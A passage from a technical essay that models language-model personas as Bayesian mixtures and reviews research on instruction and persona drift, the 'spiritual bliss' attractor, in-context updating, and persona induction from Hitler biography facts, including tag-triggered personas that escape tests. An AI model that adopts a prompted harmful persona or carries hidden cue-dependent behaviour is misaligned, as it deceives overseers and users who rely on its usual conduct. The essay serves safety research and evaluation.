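The last sum is 1 because the rude mode's probabilities add up to 1. So the expected next weight equals the current weight, which makes $w$ a martingale. The proof doesn't require the sentences within a mode to be independent, and it works for each mode in a mixture of many.

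The help-desk model shows how this works for one sampled sentence, starting from a weight of 1%.

| Sentence the model writes | How often | New weight of the rude mode | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Happy to help with that." | 58.5% | 0.17% | 0.1% |
| "The shop opens at nine." | 40% | 1% | 0.4% |
| "Work it out yourself." | 1.5% | 33.6% | 0.5% |
| Average | | | 1% |

Nardo was right that a step towards the bad mode can be much larger than a step away from it. An insult raises the bad mode's weight by 32.6 percentage points, while a pleasantry lowers it by only 0.83. But the larger steps are proportionally rarer. Pleasantries are about 39 times as common as insults, so the average weight stays the same.

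In a single conversation, however, the rude mode's weight converges to 0 or 1. By a standard theorem, a martingale confined between two limits converges with probability 1, and because the help-desk modes remain distinguishable, the weight can't settle anywhere in between. The average weight across conversations is still 1%, so 1% of conversations settle in the rude mode and 99% in the polite one. If a user's prompt has first raised the weight to 50.3%, about half of the continuations settle in each mode.

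By Ville's inequality, another standard result, a weight that starts at $w$ has at most a $w/c$ chance of ever reaching a level $c$. So no more than 2% of unprompted conversations ever reach a 50% probability of the rude mode, however long they run. A user can raise the probability to 50% with two sentences, if each is ten times as probable under the rude mode.

We could run version A by secretly drawing a mode and writing every sentence in it, or by sampling each sentence from the current blend, without drawing a mode, and updating $w$ afterwards. Any given text is equally likely under both procedures. A language model resembles the second, because everything it carries from one sentence to the next comes from the text. An early insult therefore makes later insults more likely within a single conversation, but this effect doesn't change the rude share across all conversations.

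### Nardo's replies

In the comments, Nardo conceded that the objection might be mathematically right but doubted that the example was realistic. Nardo argued that training would already have removed characters that misbehave half the time, and that the remaining ones would be deceptive from the start, each with its own trigger phrase.

Good behaviour is weaker evidence against such a character. Suppose it starts with a weight of 1% and reveals itself with a probability of 1 in 1,000 per sentence. After 1,000 good sentences its weight is still 0.37%, but the chance, measured from the start, that it ever reveals itself is still 1%. If it waits for a user to write the trigger phrase, the cause is text the model didn't write, and the martingale result doesn't apply.

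Nardo also wrote that "attractor" might be the wrong word, because a luigi's weight grows slowly and can fall again, whereas a waluigi's weight can jump to 100% in one step and stay there. This fairly describes a single conversation, and it is compatible with a constant average across conversations.

A commenter then offered a better defence of the original claim, based on the limited amount of text a model can use. Suppose the model uses only the last ten outputs, and Waluigi produces nothing but Bs after its first B. If the model starts from even odds between Luigi and Waluigi for each new output, the probability of Waluigi never falls below 1 in 1,025. The chance of a B therefore never falls below 1 in 2,050, and no text returns to Luigi after a B. Of the texts that reach ten As, half switch within about 1,400 more outputs, and all of them switch eventually.

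Nardo agreed that limited memory favours waluigis, but withdrew the claim that the transition is inevitable, because a conversation can also get stuck in other behaviours, such as repeating one word forever.

The defence also depends on assuming even odds. A model trained on 1,000-output documents from these two programs would learn that a B follows ten As only about one time in a million, because almost every Waluigi document has shown a B long before. It would then take about 700,000 more outputs for half of the texts that reached ten As to switch. So forgetting can have little effect on a real conversation even when it makes a transition certain in an endless one.

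### What makes the average move

The martingale result assumes that the mixture updates correctly, that it samples from its exact probabilities, and that no one else adds text. If any of these assumptions fails, the average can drift.

Suppose first that the mode can change, and that a text that starts politely turns rude with probability p = 0.002 per sentence and never turns back (q = 0). Then 63% of such texts will have turned rude after 500 sentences. One commenter on Nardo's post expected something similar in fiction, because characters who seem good and turn out bad are more common than villains who reform. A model that had learned this pattern would drift towards the bad mode, which would be correct as a prediction of fiction.

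The average share of rude texts rises when more texts are turning rude than recovering, which depends on how many texts are in each mode as well as on the rates. In Version C the rates are very unequal, but as many texts recover as turn rude, so the average stays at 1%. When both rates are 0.002 and all texts start politely, 43% are in the rude mode after 500 sentences.

A correct model's forecast for any fixed step stays the same on average, even when the current mode drifts. If each step has a 0.002 chance of switching to the rude mode and no chance of switching back (p = 0.002, q = 0), the model gives a 63% chance, before the text begins, that the 500th step will end in the rude mode. That forecast rises and falls as the text unfolds, but its average across all possible texts stays at 63%.

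The average weight of a mode also drifts when the model updates incorrectly on its own output. If the help-desk model counts the evidence from its own sentences at half strength, the average weight of the rude mode falls from 1% to 0.74% after one sentence. If it counts that evidence at double strength, the average rises to 1.85%. While a mode is rare, overreaction raises its average weight and underreaction lowers it.

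The sampling method can have a similar effect. In the common technique of nucleus sampling, the system chooses only among the most probable next tokens, up to a total probability such as 90%. If the system applied this rule to whole sentences, the help-desk model would never write the insult, and the average weight would fall to 0.51% after one sentence.

Text that the model did not write can move the average in either direction. In Wolf and colleagues' conversation theorem, for example, the user's messages offset the model's polite replies.

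### Instructions in long conversations

Real models do drift in long conversations, and each possible cause should affect behaviour differently. If a model switches modes by itself, it should do so even when nothing the other speaker writes suggests another mode. If the prompt's influence fades, behaviour should return to what it would be without the prompt. If the model treats the other speaker's text as new evidence, behaviour should move towards whatever that text suggests.

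In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French" or an instruction to be very happy. In each round, they replaced the latest message to one copy with a test question, and a short program scored how well the answer followed that copy's instruction. They averaged the scores over 200 conversations between copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, a larger version of the chat model that Wolf and colleagues tested.

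The chatbot gradually stopped following its own instruction and began to follow its partner's. The switch to the partner's instruction suggests that the partner's messages supplied new evidence, since losing its own instruction would not explain why the chatbot took up another speaker's. This happened even though the chatbot's earlier replies mostly followed the original instruction and should have reinforced it.

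Li and colleagues also found evidence of fading. They measured how much weight one attention component in a smaller Llama 2 model gave to the system prompt. This share stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. The drop therefore coincided with the other speaker's text, not the model's own output. If the model had spread its attention evenly over the growing text, the share would have fallen during the reply as well. Li and colleagues note that attention and obedience falling together doesn't prove that one causes the other.

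They then tried three remedies on LLaMA2-chat-70B. Increasing the attention paid to the system prompt helped most early in the conversation, and repeating the prompt before the user's messages helped most later. The third remedy, closely related to the context extrapolation of Douglas and colleagues, exaggerates the system prompt's effect on the model's predictions. It worked very well in the first round but poorly in longer conversations. Fading of the prompt's effect would explain this, because exaggerating an effect does little once it has nearly disappeared. The results of repetition are harder to interpret, because repeating the prompt both adds new evidence and brings the instruction closer.

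These models are old, but the problem persists. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews later work in which models of several architectures followed instructions less reliably as conversations grew longer. It also describes a 2024 study in which models stopped following users' constraints and returned to their default responses, as one would expect from fading.

### Personas in long conversations

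A model can drift from its usual persona even when it has no system prompt. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They recorded each model's internal state while it answered as its usual assistant persona and while it played characters from a list of 275, such as a pirate or a ghost. They then took the difference between the average states in the two cases as a direction, the "Assistant Axis", and used it to track how close the model was to its usual persona.

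Other language models played the users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The three models stayed close to the assistant persona in conversations about coding or writing, but moved well away from it when the user had emotional problems or wanted to discuss the nature of AI.

The latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis during its next reply, but only 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends more on the latest message than on where the model was before. This suggests that the model moves because of new evidence from the other speaker. If its own output caused the drift, its position should depend heavily on its previous position.

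The argument is indirect because the analysis didn't test the previous position and the latest message against each other as predictors. The simulated user also wrote each message in response to the model, so the model's output could have influenced its later replies through the user.

In a separate experiment, the researchers assigned a role in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. The further the first reply was from the assistant persona, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But the assigned role could have influenced both replies, so this isn't clear evidence that the first reply made the second harmful.

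*ContextEcho* (2026) examined much longer coding sessions, with 23 models from ten organisations. Some models drifted almost at once, others drifted after tens of steps, and one hardly changed over as many as 1,500 steps. Restating the instruction was an effective remedy. Compaction, which replaces older text with a summary to save space, did not reliably restore the original persona, though one might expect it to if the only problem were the amount of text after the instruction. A coding session mixes the user's requests with files, program output and the model's own text, so these results don't show which of them caused the drift.

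### When two models talk to each other

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), a report on the models' behaviour and safety tests, describes 200 open-ended conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4. In 90% to 100% of them, the two copies soon turned to philosophical questions about consciousness. They went on to express intense gratitude, and by the 30th turn most conversations had reached spiritual themes, strings of emoji or empty messages. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

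When two copies of a model talk to each other, each receives the other's replies in the place where a user's messages normally go. If the model were predicting a user's message there, it would presumably write something quite different from an assistant's reply. The conversation is therefore not a sample from one model's distribution over conversations, even though no human takes part. Each copy's output is outside text for the other, so the martingale result doesn't apply.

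Nardo suggests a mechanism of this kind in a later post, *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*. Each speaker has a hidden state that changes in response to the other's last message. If every exchange makes the conversation a little simpler, more certain or more about itself, the conversation ends up where that quality can't increase any further. Nardo calls this a hidden Markov model, but in the standard version the visible text doesn't affect the next hidden state, as each message does here. Nardo also considers two other explanations, that the models prefer the "spiritual bliss" state or that they fall into it when they reach the limits of their abilities.

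A single mode could also produce the nearly uniform ending. Just as one author can take a novel from courtship to marriage, one mode might begin these conversations with philosophy and end them in silence. In that case the model would have given this ending a high probability from the first turn. The transcripts alone don't show whether the model switched modes or stayed in one that typically develops this way.

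About 13% of automated safety tests reached the same state within 50 turns, including tests in which Claude had a specific task, so the ending was not specific to pairs of copies. Reaching that state also depended on the conversation continuing. When the copies could stop at any time, they did so after about seven turns, usually after discussing philosophy and expressing thanks but before reaching any of the later stages.

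Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. When a model debated a copy of itself, numerical representations of the meaning and style of its last replies fell in a region characteristic of that model. This also happened when no sides were assigned, so the debate roles were not the cause. Pairing a model with a different one helps to separate its own tendency from its partner's influence.

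When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each debated a copy of itself. Ko and Geiping also measured how far each model moved towards its partner's usual endpoint, on a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (all the way). Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least, at 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.67. Random variation between runs can push this measure above zero even if the partner has no influence, because the movement and the scale are both measured from the same endpoint, the one the model reached when debating itself.

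Scores for conversational habits support the idea that partners matter, though. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself more than the other models did, and models that debated it picked up the habit. In those debates, the other speaker's turns provided new evidence. Self-debates ended differently for different models, which suggests that each model also tends to move in its own direction.

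### Recovery partway through an answer

Drift into a bad mode does less harm if the model can also leave it. Suppose, as before, that a text starts politely and turns rude with probability p = 0.002 per sentence. The harm then depends heavily on q, the rate at which the text becomes polite again.

| Chance of recovery per sentence (q) | Rude share after 500 sentences | Long-run rude share | Average length of a rude stretch |
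|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 100% | Permanent |
| 0.002 | 43% | 50% | 500 sentences |
| 0.02 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 50 sentences |
| 0.198 | 1% | 1% | About 5 sentences |

Training a model to correct itself partway through an answer means raising q. A developer could use examples in which an answer begins badly, then stops and continues properly. If the training data contained only answers that were good or bad throughout, it would include no such recoveries, so the model might continue a bad opening even if it rarely wrote one.

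The examples will also raise p if the model learns to produce the bad openings as well as correct them. Doubling both p and q would halve the length of rude stretches but leave the long-run rude share the same when both rates are small. The developer can avoid raising p by training the model to predict only the correction, with the bad opening given as context.

Testing for recovery requires more than one bad sentence. After one insult, version A still has a 66% chance of being in the polite mode, so a civil continuation may not be a recovery. After ten insults, version A is almost certainly in the rude mode and keeps insulting customers in about half of its sentences. Version C returns to the polite mode after about five sentences on average. A researcher could therefore begin the model's turn with many bad sentences and measure how the rate of bad sentences changes as the model continues.

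## Do trained models weigh a prompt as Bayes' rule would?

Bayes' rule compares the probability of a prompt under one mode with its probability under another. A language model assigns a probability to any text, including a user's prompt, but these probabilities measure evidence about a mode only if training made them accurate. The training that turns a base model into an assistant usually doesn't teach it to predict the user's words.

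### The user's side of the conversation

Training a base model reduces its loss, which for each text is the sum of −log P(word | earlier words) over every word. As Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025) explain in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, this sum is also the size of the compressed text if a program uses the model's probabilities to encode each word in turn. A model that identifies the kind of text early can encode the rest in fewer bits. Training therefore rewards a model for weighing the earlier part of a text well, whenever that helps to predict the later part.

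In post-training, developers typically train the model on example conversations and calculate the loss only on the assistant's replies. They often follow this with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring replies more probable and isn't designed to match the proportions in any set of texts. Neither step corrects the probabilities the model assigns to users' messages.

The model still learns how to respond to those messages. Suppose a developer trains the help-desk model on 1,000 conversations. Customers are insulting in 100 of them, and 1 of those 100 gets a rude reply. Of the other 900, 9 get a rude reply. The model learns to reply rudely 1% of the time, whether or not the customer is insulting, but it doesn't learn that a tenth of customers are insulting.

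That result agrees with Bayes' rule. Insults occur in 10% of the conversations with rude replies and in 10% of the others, so an insult has a likelihood ratio of 1. But the developer's choice of conversations determines this ratio, and it cannot be inferred from the probability the model assigns to the insult.

Researchers can infer the evidence a prompt effectively supplies by measuring the log odds between rude and polite replies after the prompt and subtracting the log odds without it. For a single prompt, the result can't conflict with Bayes' rule, because some likelihood ratio always gives the observed odds.

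We can test the mixture account only by checking how the effects of different prompts combine. If an assistant works like version A, the evidence from two sentences should add up, and their order shouldn't matter. Further sentences of the same kind should keep adding evidence, and text sampled from the model itself should, on average, leave its predictions unchanged.

### One equation for examples and steering

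Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured how evidence adds up in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used five personas that the model rarely adopts unprompted, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. Each persona had 1,000 questions about whether a given statement was something the model would say. The persona's answer was "Yes" to half of them and "No" to the rest, so the model could not match the persona by always giving the same answer. The researchers put up to 128 questions with the persona's answers in the prompt, then measured the probability that the model gave to the persona's answer to a new question.

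They combined this with activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers to its internal state. They calculated the list as the difference between the model's average states on two contrasting sets of prompts, and added it at various strengths $m$. With $N$ examples in the prompt, their equation for the log odds between the persona and the default behaviour is

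$$\ln\frac{P(\text{persona})}{P(\text{default})} = b + a\,m + c\,N^{1-d}$$

The paper writes γ and α for $c$ and $d$. The constant $b$ is the log odds before any examples or steering. If $d$ were zero, every example would add the same evidence, as in version A. With $d$ between 0 and 1, each example adds less than the one before, but the total still grows without limit. Wolf and colleagues allow for this kind of decline in the weaker form of their theorem.

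Behaviour can change suddenly as examples are added. Suppose, for example, that $b = -6$, $c = 1$ and $d = 1/2$, and that there is no steering. The persona's probability is then 0.2% with no examples, 5% with nine, 50% with 36 and 95% with 81. Steering that adds 2 nats moves the 50% point from 36 examples to 16, and steering that removes 2 nats moves it to 64.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants to the model's average behaviour and predicted the results for steering strengths left out of the fit. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98. It was 0.97 for the number of examples at which the persona becomes more probable than the default. They found similar patterns in models from the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, and on a task in which the prompt gave new meanings to the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative".

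This is good evidence that log odds are a natural scale for both interventions, but weaker evidence for a mixture. The researchers picked behaviours they expected to reach nearly 100% within 128 examples, so the results can't show whether other behaviours have a lower ceiling. Every example also favoured the same persona, and the test question came straight after the final example, so the experiment did not test whether the order of examples matters or whether their effect fades.

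They interpret steering as a change in the prior and examples as evidence. This interpretation doesn't follow from the equation alone, because a constant amount of extra evidence would have the same effect as a different prior. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, became unpredictable at high strengths, and had no clear effect in some models, such as Phi-4-mini.

### Coin flips

With personas, nobody knows how much evidence each example should provide. A coin with an unknown bias avoids this problem because the correct probability can be calculated. Each possible bias acts as a mode, and if all biases are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$ that the next flip is heads after $h$ heads in $n$ flips.

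*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested open models with up to about 12 billion parameters on predicting coin flips. With no example flips in the prompt, every model favoured heads. When the prompt stated the coin's bias in words, the base models gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%, largely regardless of the stated bias. The instruction-tuned versions did slightly better, mainly when the stated bias was close to 0% or 100%. Example flips had much more effect. Three improved the predictions considerably, although even 100 did not make them exact.

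The researchers then used a coin that lands heads 75% of the time for the first 50 flips and one that lands heads 25% of the time for the next 50. An update that counts all flips equally didn't fit the models' predictions. An update that multiplies the weight of all earlier evidence by a constant at each new flip fit better. A constant of 1 would mean no forgetting.

| Model | Fitted constant | Weight of the latest flip in the long run |
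|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 51% |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 0.31 | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.47 | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 31% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.91 | 9% |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 12% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 0.33 | 67% |

The last column is one minus the constant. If the models weighted all flips equally, the latest of 50 flips would have a weight of only about 2%.

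Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models broadly follow Bayes' rule and that most errors come from poor priors. The lowest constants are hard to reconcile with that conclusion, because they mean a single flip can outweigh everything before it. Some forgetting is correct when a coin can change, as version C showed. But the researchers fitted only the fading-memory rule, not the hidden Markov update, so their results don't show which describes the models better. The researchers also suggest that instruction tuning makes models forget faster, but this was true of only two of the three pairs in the table.

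*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) later found a different error in larger models. The study gave seven instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, 100 flips one message at a time. The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction, but the smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%. The smaller models' predictions could also differ visibly depending on whether the flips came in a single prompt or over several turns, although under the odds rule the same flips should count equally either way.

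The researchers did not test base models, so the overreaction could come from size, post-training or both. They cite earlier findings that post-training makes models overconfident.

### Recognising a mode and using it

In a second task, Samanta and colleagues described four types of film viewer, gave the models 50 ratings from one viewer, and asked for the viewer's type and their rating of another film. They removed the titles and genres, so the models had to rely on the ratings. Asking for both the type and the new rating separates the two factors in the reweighting formula, which are the probability of a mode and what follows if that mode is at work.

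Each answer was scored by its total variation distance from the exact Bayesian one, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100. From the smallest Llama model to the largest, the distance fell from 61 to 45 for the viewer's type but rose from 28 to 53 for the film rating. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was among the best at identifying the type, at 47, but the worst at predicting the rating, at 66.

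A model can get better at recognising a mode without predicting what comes next any better. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the prompt gave only each type's average rating for each film, while the Bayesian reference used the full distribution of ratings. A model that identified the viewer correctly would still do badly if it put nearly all its probability on the score closest to the average. Naming the most likely type in the question improved some models' predictions, but not reliably.

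Conversation can also affect the result. In another task, the researchers used 100 Reddit posts asking whether the poster was at fault in a dispute. Each model judged every post in two formats. In one, the model received the facts piece by piece, with neutral acknowledgements in between. In the other, a simulated user gave the facts and the model replied to each message. In conversation, the models gave a lower probability that the user was at fault, especially early on. The user's manner (neutral, apologetic or defensive) made no clear difference to the average final verdict, so the bias probably doesn't come from emotional wording alone. It might come from the model's own sympathetic replies, which remain in the text it reads, but the experiment didn't isolate their effect.

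### Sampling from the model

The martingale property, proved earlier for mixtures, provides a test that doesn't depend on predicting the user's words. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied it to exchangeable data, such as flips of a single coin, for which every order of the same observations is equally probable.

After 50 flips of a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, the forecast for the hundredth future flip should be the same as for the next one. The researchers gave models 50 flips, let them generate more, and checked whether the average drifted. They also checked whether generated flips that were far apart were as strongly related as neighbouring ones, as exchangeability requires. For each check, they used a Bayesian reference model to work out how much variation to expect by chance.

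The models were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some tests, GPT-4. Most passed when they generated 25 further coin flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures were more common when they generated 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve instead of coin flips, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated. In a task with verbal descriptions of patients, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed.

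Falck and colleagues concluded that these results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. They concentrated on fairly short samples because a model has more chances to go off course in longer ones. If the chance is 1% at each step, the model will go off course at some point in 22% of samples of 25 flips and 63% of samples of 100.

Their conclusion holds for exchangeable data, but failing the two checks doesn't show that a model breaks Bayes' rule in general. Version C updates exactly by Bayes' rule and would still fail both. After four rude sentences, its forecast is much more polite for the twentieth sentence than for the next one, and distant sentences are less closely related than neighbouring ones. Versions A and B would both pass, so the checks distinguish a fixed mode from one that changes, but not a mixture from a model that ignores its context.

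*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) defines the property for a sequence of answers that the model itself generates, without assuming that order is irrelevant. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that a model can ignore the order of its context and still lack the property. For example, a help-desk model that counts all evidence at double strength gives the same odds for any order of the same sentences. But as the previous section showed, one step of its own output raises the average weight of the rude mode from 1% to 1.85%.

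Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, agree that order affects the models' predictions, but object to treating the question as pass or fail, since the resulting loss can be measured. A model's extra loss compared with a Bayesian predictor is the sum of the KL divergences between their predictions. For example, if the correct probability of heads is 50% and a model gives 60%, the extra loss is 0.02 nats per flip, or about 2 nats over 100 flips.

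The researchers found that the models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones than to those of a simple alternative that uses the observed frequencies without a prior. They traced the order effects to positional encoding, the part of a transformer that represents where each token stands in the text. Such errors may survive training because training does little to correct an error that adds only 0.02 nats to the loss. But an error that hardly affects the prediction of ordinary text could still matter in practice, by letting an unusual prompt bring out a rare mode.

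### Tracking a hidden state

Language models can also learn to predict sequences whose hidden state changes. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025) generated symbols from 234 hidden Markov models and gave them to Qwen and Llama models without training the models further. They used 4,096 sequences of 2,048 symbols for each setting. They compared the predictions with those of the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most likely sequence of hidden states, and they gave the algorithm the true switching rates.

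The language models approached the algorithm's accuracy when the sequences were fairly predictable and the hidden state changed quickly. They also learned faster and more reliably than standard methods for estimating a hidden Markov model from the same data. The researchers controlled the speed of change with a number that equals $1-p-q$ for two states, and tested values of 0.5, 0.75, 0.95 and 0.99. At 0.95 and above, the language models needed much longer sequences. Version C, at 0.8, lies within the tested range, and version A corresponds to 1.

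The models' success with fast-changing states is not strong evidence that they track those states, because Dai and colleagues show that a predictor using only the last few symbols can do nearly as well in those cases as one using the whole history. A long memory matters most when states last a long time, which is where the models struggled. The data were also strings of artificial symbols, so the results show what the models can learn from a prompt but don't establish that politeness or personas follow the same rules.

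More direct evidence of tracking comes from inside a small network. Shai, Riechers and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a four-layer transformer on sequences from a hidden Markov model with three states and three symbols. An ideal predictor must keep updating the probabilities of the three states. Plotted as points in a triangle, the probabilities for this process form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

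The researchers fitted a linear formula to calculate the three probabilities from the 64 numbers in the network's final internal state. The formula's outputs closely reproduced the fractal. The pattern lacked detail early in training, and it disappeared when they shuffled which probabilities went with which inputs.

The network had therefore learned to represent the probabilities of hidden states, although it was trained only to predict the next symbol. The researchers did not test whether it updated these probabilities by the correct rule. They also used only processes that keep moving between all their states, which excludes mixtures such as version A. Xie and colleagues did train networks on a mixture, GINC, in which each document keeps one concept throughout, but they measured only the networks' accuracy.

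### Personas from harmless facts

Harmless details can also bring out an unwanted persona in a much larger model. In the 2026 post *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B questions and answers based on Adolf Hitler's biography. No single answer revealed whose biography it was. They then asked five questions about the model's identity, such as its name and birthplace, and five unrelated ones, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They asked each question in a separate conversation, with 20 repetitions, and used another model to judge the answers.

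Half of the identity answers matched Hitler when the prompt contained about six facts, and nearly all did when it contained 15. The average alignment score for the unrelated questions, a rating of how acceptable the answers were, fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100, according to the post's summary. Elsewhere, the post gives a score of 20 to 30 for prompts with 32 facts. In GPT-4.1, the share of matching identity answers levelled off at about 90%, and the alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80.

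The shares followed an S-shaped curve that the equation from Bigelow and colleagues fitted well. The effect also appeared in Qwen3-Next 80B and GPT-OSS 120B, though GPT-OSS was more resistant. On a broader set of 38 questions, Llama's alignment score fell less, from about 91 to 74.

Facts about American presidents worked less well, producing answers in character 40% to 60% of the time with 32 examples. Lists of German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names produced essentially no change of persona, even with 90 examples, although earlier researchers had changed models' behaviour by fine-tuning them on the same material. Berczi and colleagues suggest that a prompt can select a persona only if it is coherent and common in the training text. This fits the GINC findings, where prompts failed to teach concepts absent from training.

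Readers of the post questioned what the facts were evidence of. One reader repeated some of the experiments and found that the model often commented on the pattern, for example by saying that the user seemed to be assembling someone's profile. The researchers had seen this too, and agreed that the effect is largely role-play, in which the model works out that the user wants a particular character.

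Role-play still counts as a mode if it has its own probabilities over sentences. But the prompt is then evidence about the user's request rather than the source of the text, and post-training teaches models to recognise requests. A model could therefore respond strongly to a few examples without having learned how often users write such examples.

### When a tag decides the persona

In a further experiment, Berczi and colleagues mixed equal numbers of Hitler facts, which had special tags around them, and untagged answers from an ordinary assistant, such as a statement that it has no birthplace. Llama then took on the Hitler persona in nearly all its answers to tagged questions and stayed close to the ordinary assistant on untagged ones. When the researchers moved the tags to the assistant's answers, the pattern reversed.

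This behaviour doesn't fit a mixture of an "always Hitler" mode and an "always assistant" mode, because the mode would stay the same throughout the text and adding tags to the last question could not change it. A model that ignored its context would not respond to the tags either. A hidden Markov model with fixed switching rates doesn't fit because it would switch personas at random, whereas here the persona changes when the tag appears.

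A mixture can still describe the behaviour if the hidden choice is between rules instead of personas. Suppose there are four rules: always the assistant (prior weight 98.8%), always the persona (1%), the persona only with tags (0.1%), and the persona only without tags (0.1%). Suppose each example is ten times as probable under a rule it fits as under one it doesn't. Each pair of examples has one tagged answer from the persona and one untagged answer from the assistant.

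| Pairs in the prompt | Persona's probability, tagged question | Persona's probability, untagged question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 10% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 51% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 91% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 99% | 0.01% |

Only the third rule explains both halves of each pair, so it becomes more likely relative to the others, even though it started at 0.1%. This component behaves well whenever the question has no tags, so it doesn't satisfy Definition 5, which requires bad behaviour after every prefix. Once the rule is likely, a single tag can change the model's behaviour completely.

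### Evidence against the persona

Berczi and colleagues also tried to remove a persona with examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts without tags and then put ordinary assistant answers in the prompt. After two passes through the training data, the model gave Hitler's identity 71% of the time, and the assistant answers restored 68% of the lost alignment. After five passes, the model gave Hitler's identity 99% of the time, and the assistant answers restored 14% of the lost alignment.

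In another version of the post, Berczi and colleagues propose that a persona's log odds are the sum of a prior term, a fine-tuning term and a prompt term. Going from 71% to 99% raises the odds from about 2.4 to 1 to 99 to 1. If the terms add, the same counter-evidence would leave the persona much more probable when it starts at 99% than at 71%, as they observed. But in the models with less training, a few of the assistant's answers made the persona slightly more common at first. The researchers suggest that the question-and-answer format favoured the persona because it resembled the fine-tuning data, even though the content of the answers opposed it.

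They then fine-tuned a model to show the persona only when the question had tags. The share of answers showing the persona fell from 60% to 0% when the assistant's answers in the prompt also had tags, and rose from 60% to 72% when those answers had no tags.

Berczi and colleagues interpret this as two separate sets of odds, one for tagged text and one for untagged text. This explains why the untagged answers didn't remove the persona, but not why the persona became more common. If the two sets were fully separate, the figure should have stayed at 60%. In the model with four rules, untagged assistant answers fit "always the assistant" and "persona only with tags" equally well, so they shouldn't favour the second. The rise could be another effect of the format, or it could be chance, since the 12-point difference is slightly less than two standard errors with 100 answers in each condition.

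### Telling the structures apart

Four measurements would distinguish the three structures, but no study so far has made all of them on one model and one behaviour. The table gives their results for the help-desk models. The first three rows use a ratio of ten for each rude sentence, and the last two use the exact sentences from the original table.

| Probability of the rude mode | Version A (mixture) | Version B (context ignored) | Version C (hidden Markov) |
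|---|---|---|---|
| After four rude sentences | 99.0% | 1% | 76.6% |
| After a hundred rude sentences | Nearly 100% | 1% | 78.0% |
| After four rude sentences and twenty neutral ones | 99.0% | 1% | 1.9% |
| After two insults, then two pleasantries | 42% | 1% | 5% |
| After two pleasantries, then two insults | 42% | 1% | 67% |

A researcher can test how a model responds to more evidence by adding examples to the prompt one at a time and plotting the log odds. The plot is a straight line for a mixture with independent sentences, a flat line for a model that ignores context, and a curve that rises and then levels off for a hidden Markov model. A curve like the one given by Bigelow and colleagues' equation also bends but keeps rising, so short prompts may not be enough to distinguish it from one that levels off.

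Testing for a ceiling on a behaviour's rate requires prompts longer than a mode normally lasts, or a slow hidden Markov model will look like a mixture. It also takes many samples, because even if 300 replies in a row show the behaviour, its true rate could be as low as 99%. If the rate levels off below 100%, the mode may produce the behaviour only some of the time, as the rude mode does with insults. GPT-4.1's plateau at 90% could mean this, or that the model sometimes leaves the persona, or that the prompt sometimes has no effect.

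To test for decay, the researcher places neutral text between the evidence and the test question. A control prompt should have the same text before the evidence, so that both prompts are the same length. In version A, neither placement matters. In version C, the evidence has a weaker effect only when the neutral text comes after it.

Reordering the same sentences should make no difference in versions A and B. Later sentences count more in both version C and a fading-memory model, but one very strong sentence can distinguish the two. If its ratio is 10,000, a fading-memory model that counts the latest sentence fully gives the rude mode a probability of 99%, while version C gives it 79% because the mode may change before the next sentence.

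All four measurements can miss a persona that depends on a cue, such as a tag. Without the cue, the persona could stay rare whatever the amount, position or order of the evidence, and the model would look like version B. Researchers would have to repeat the tests with different formats and likely cues, and they could still miss a cue they didn't think to try.

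## What can prompts be relied on to control, and what takes training?

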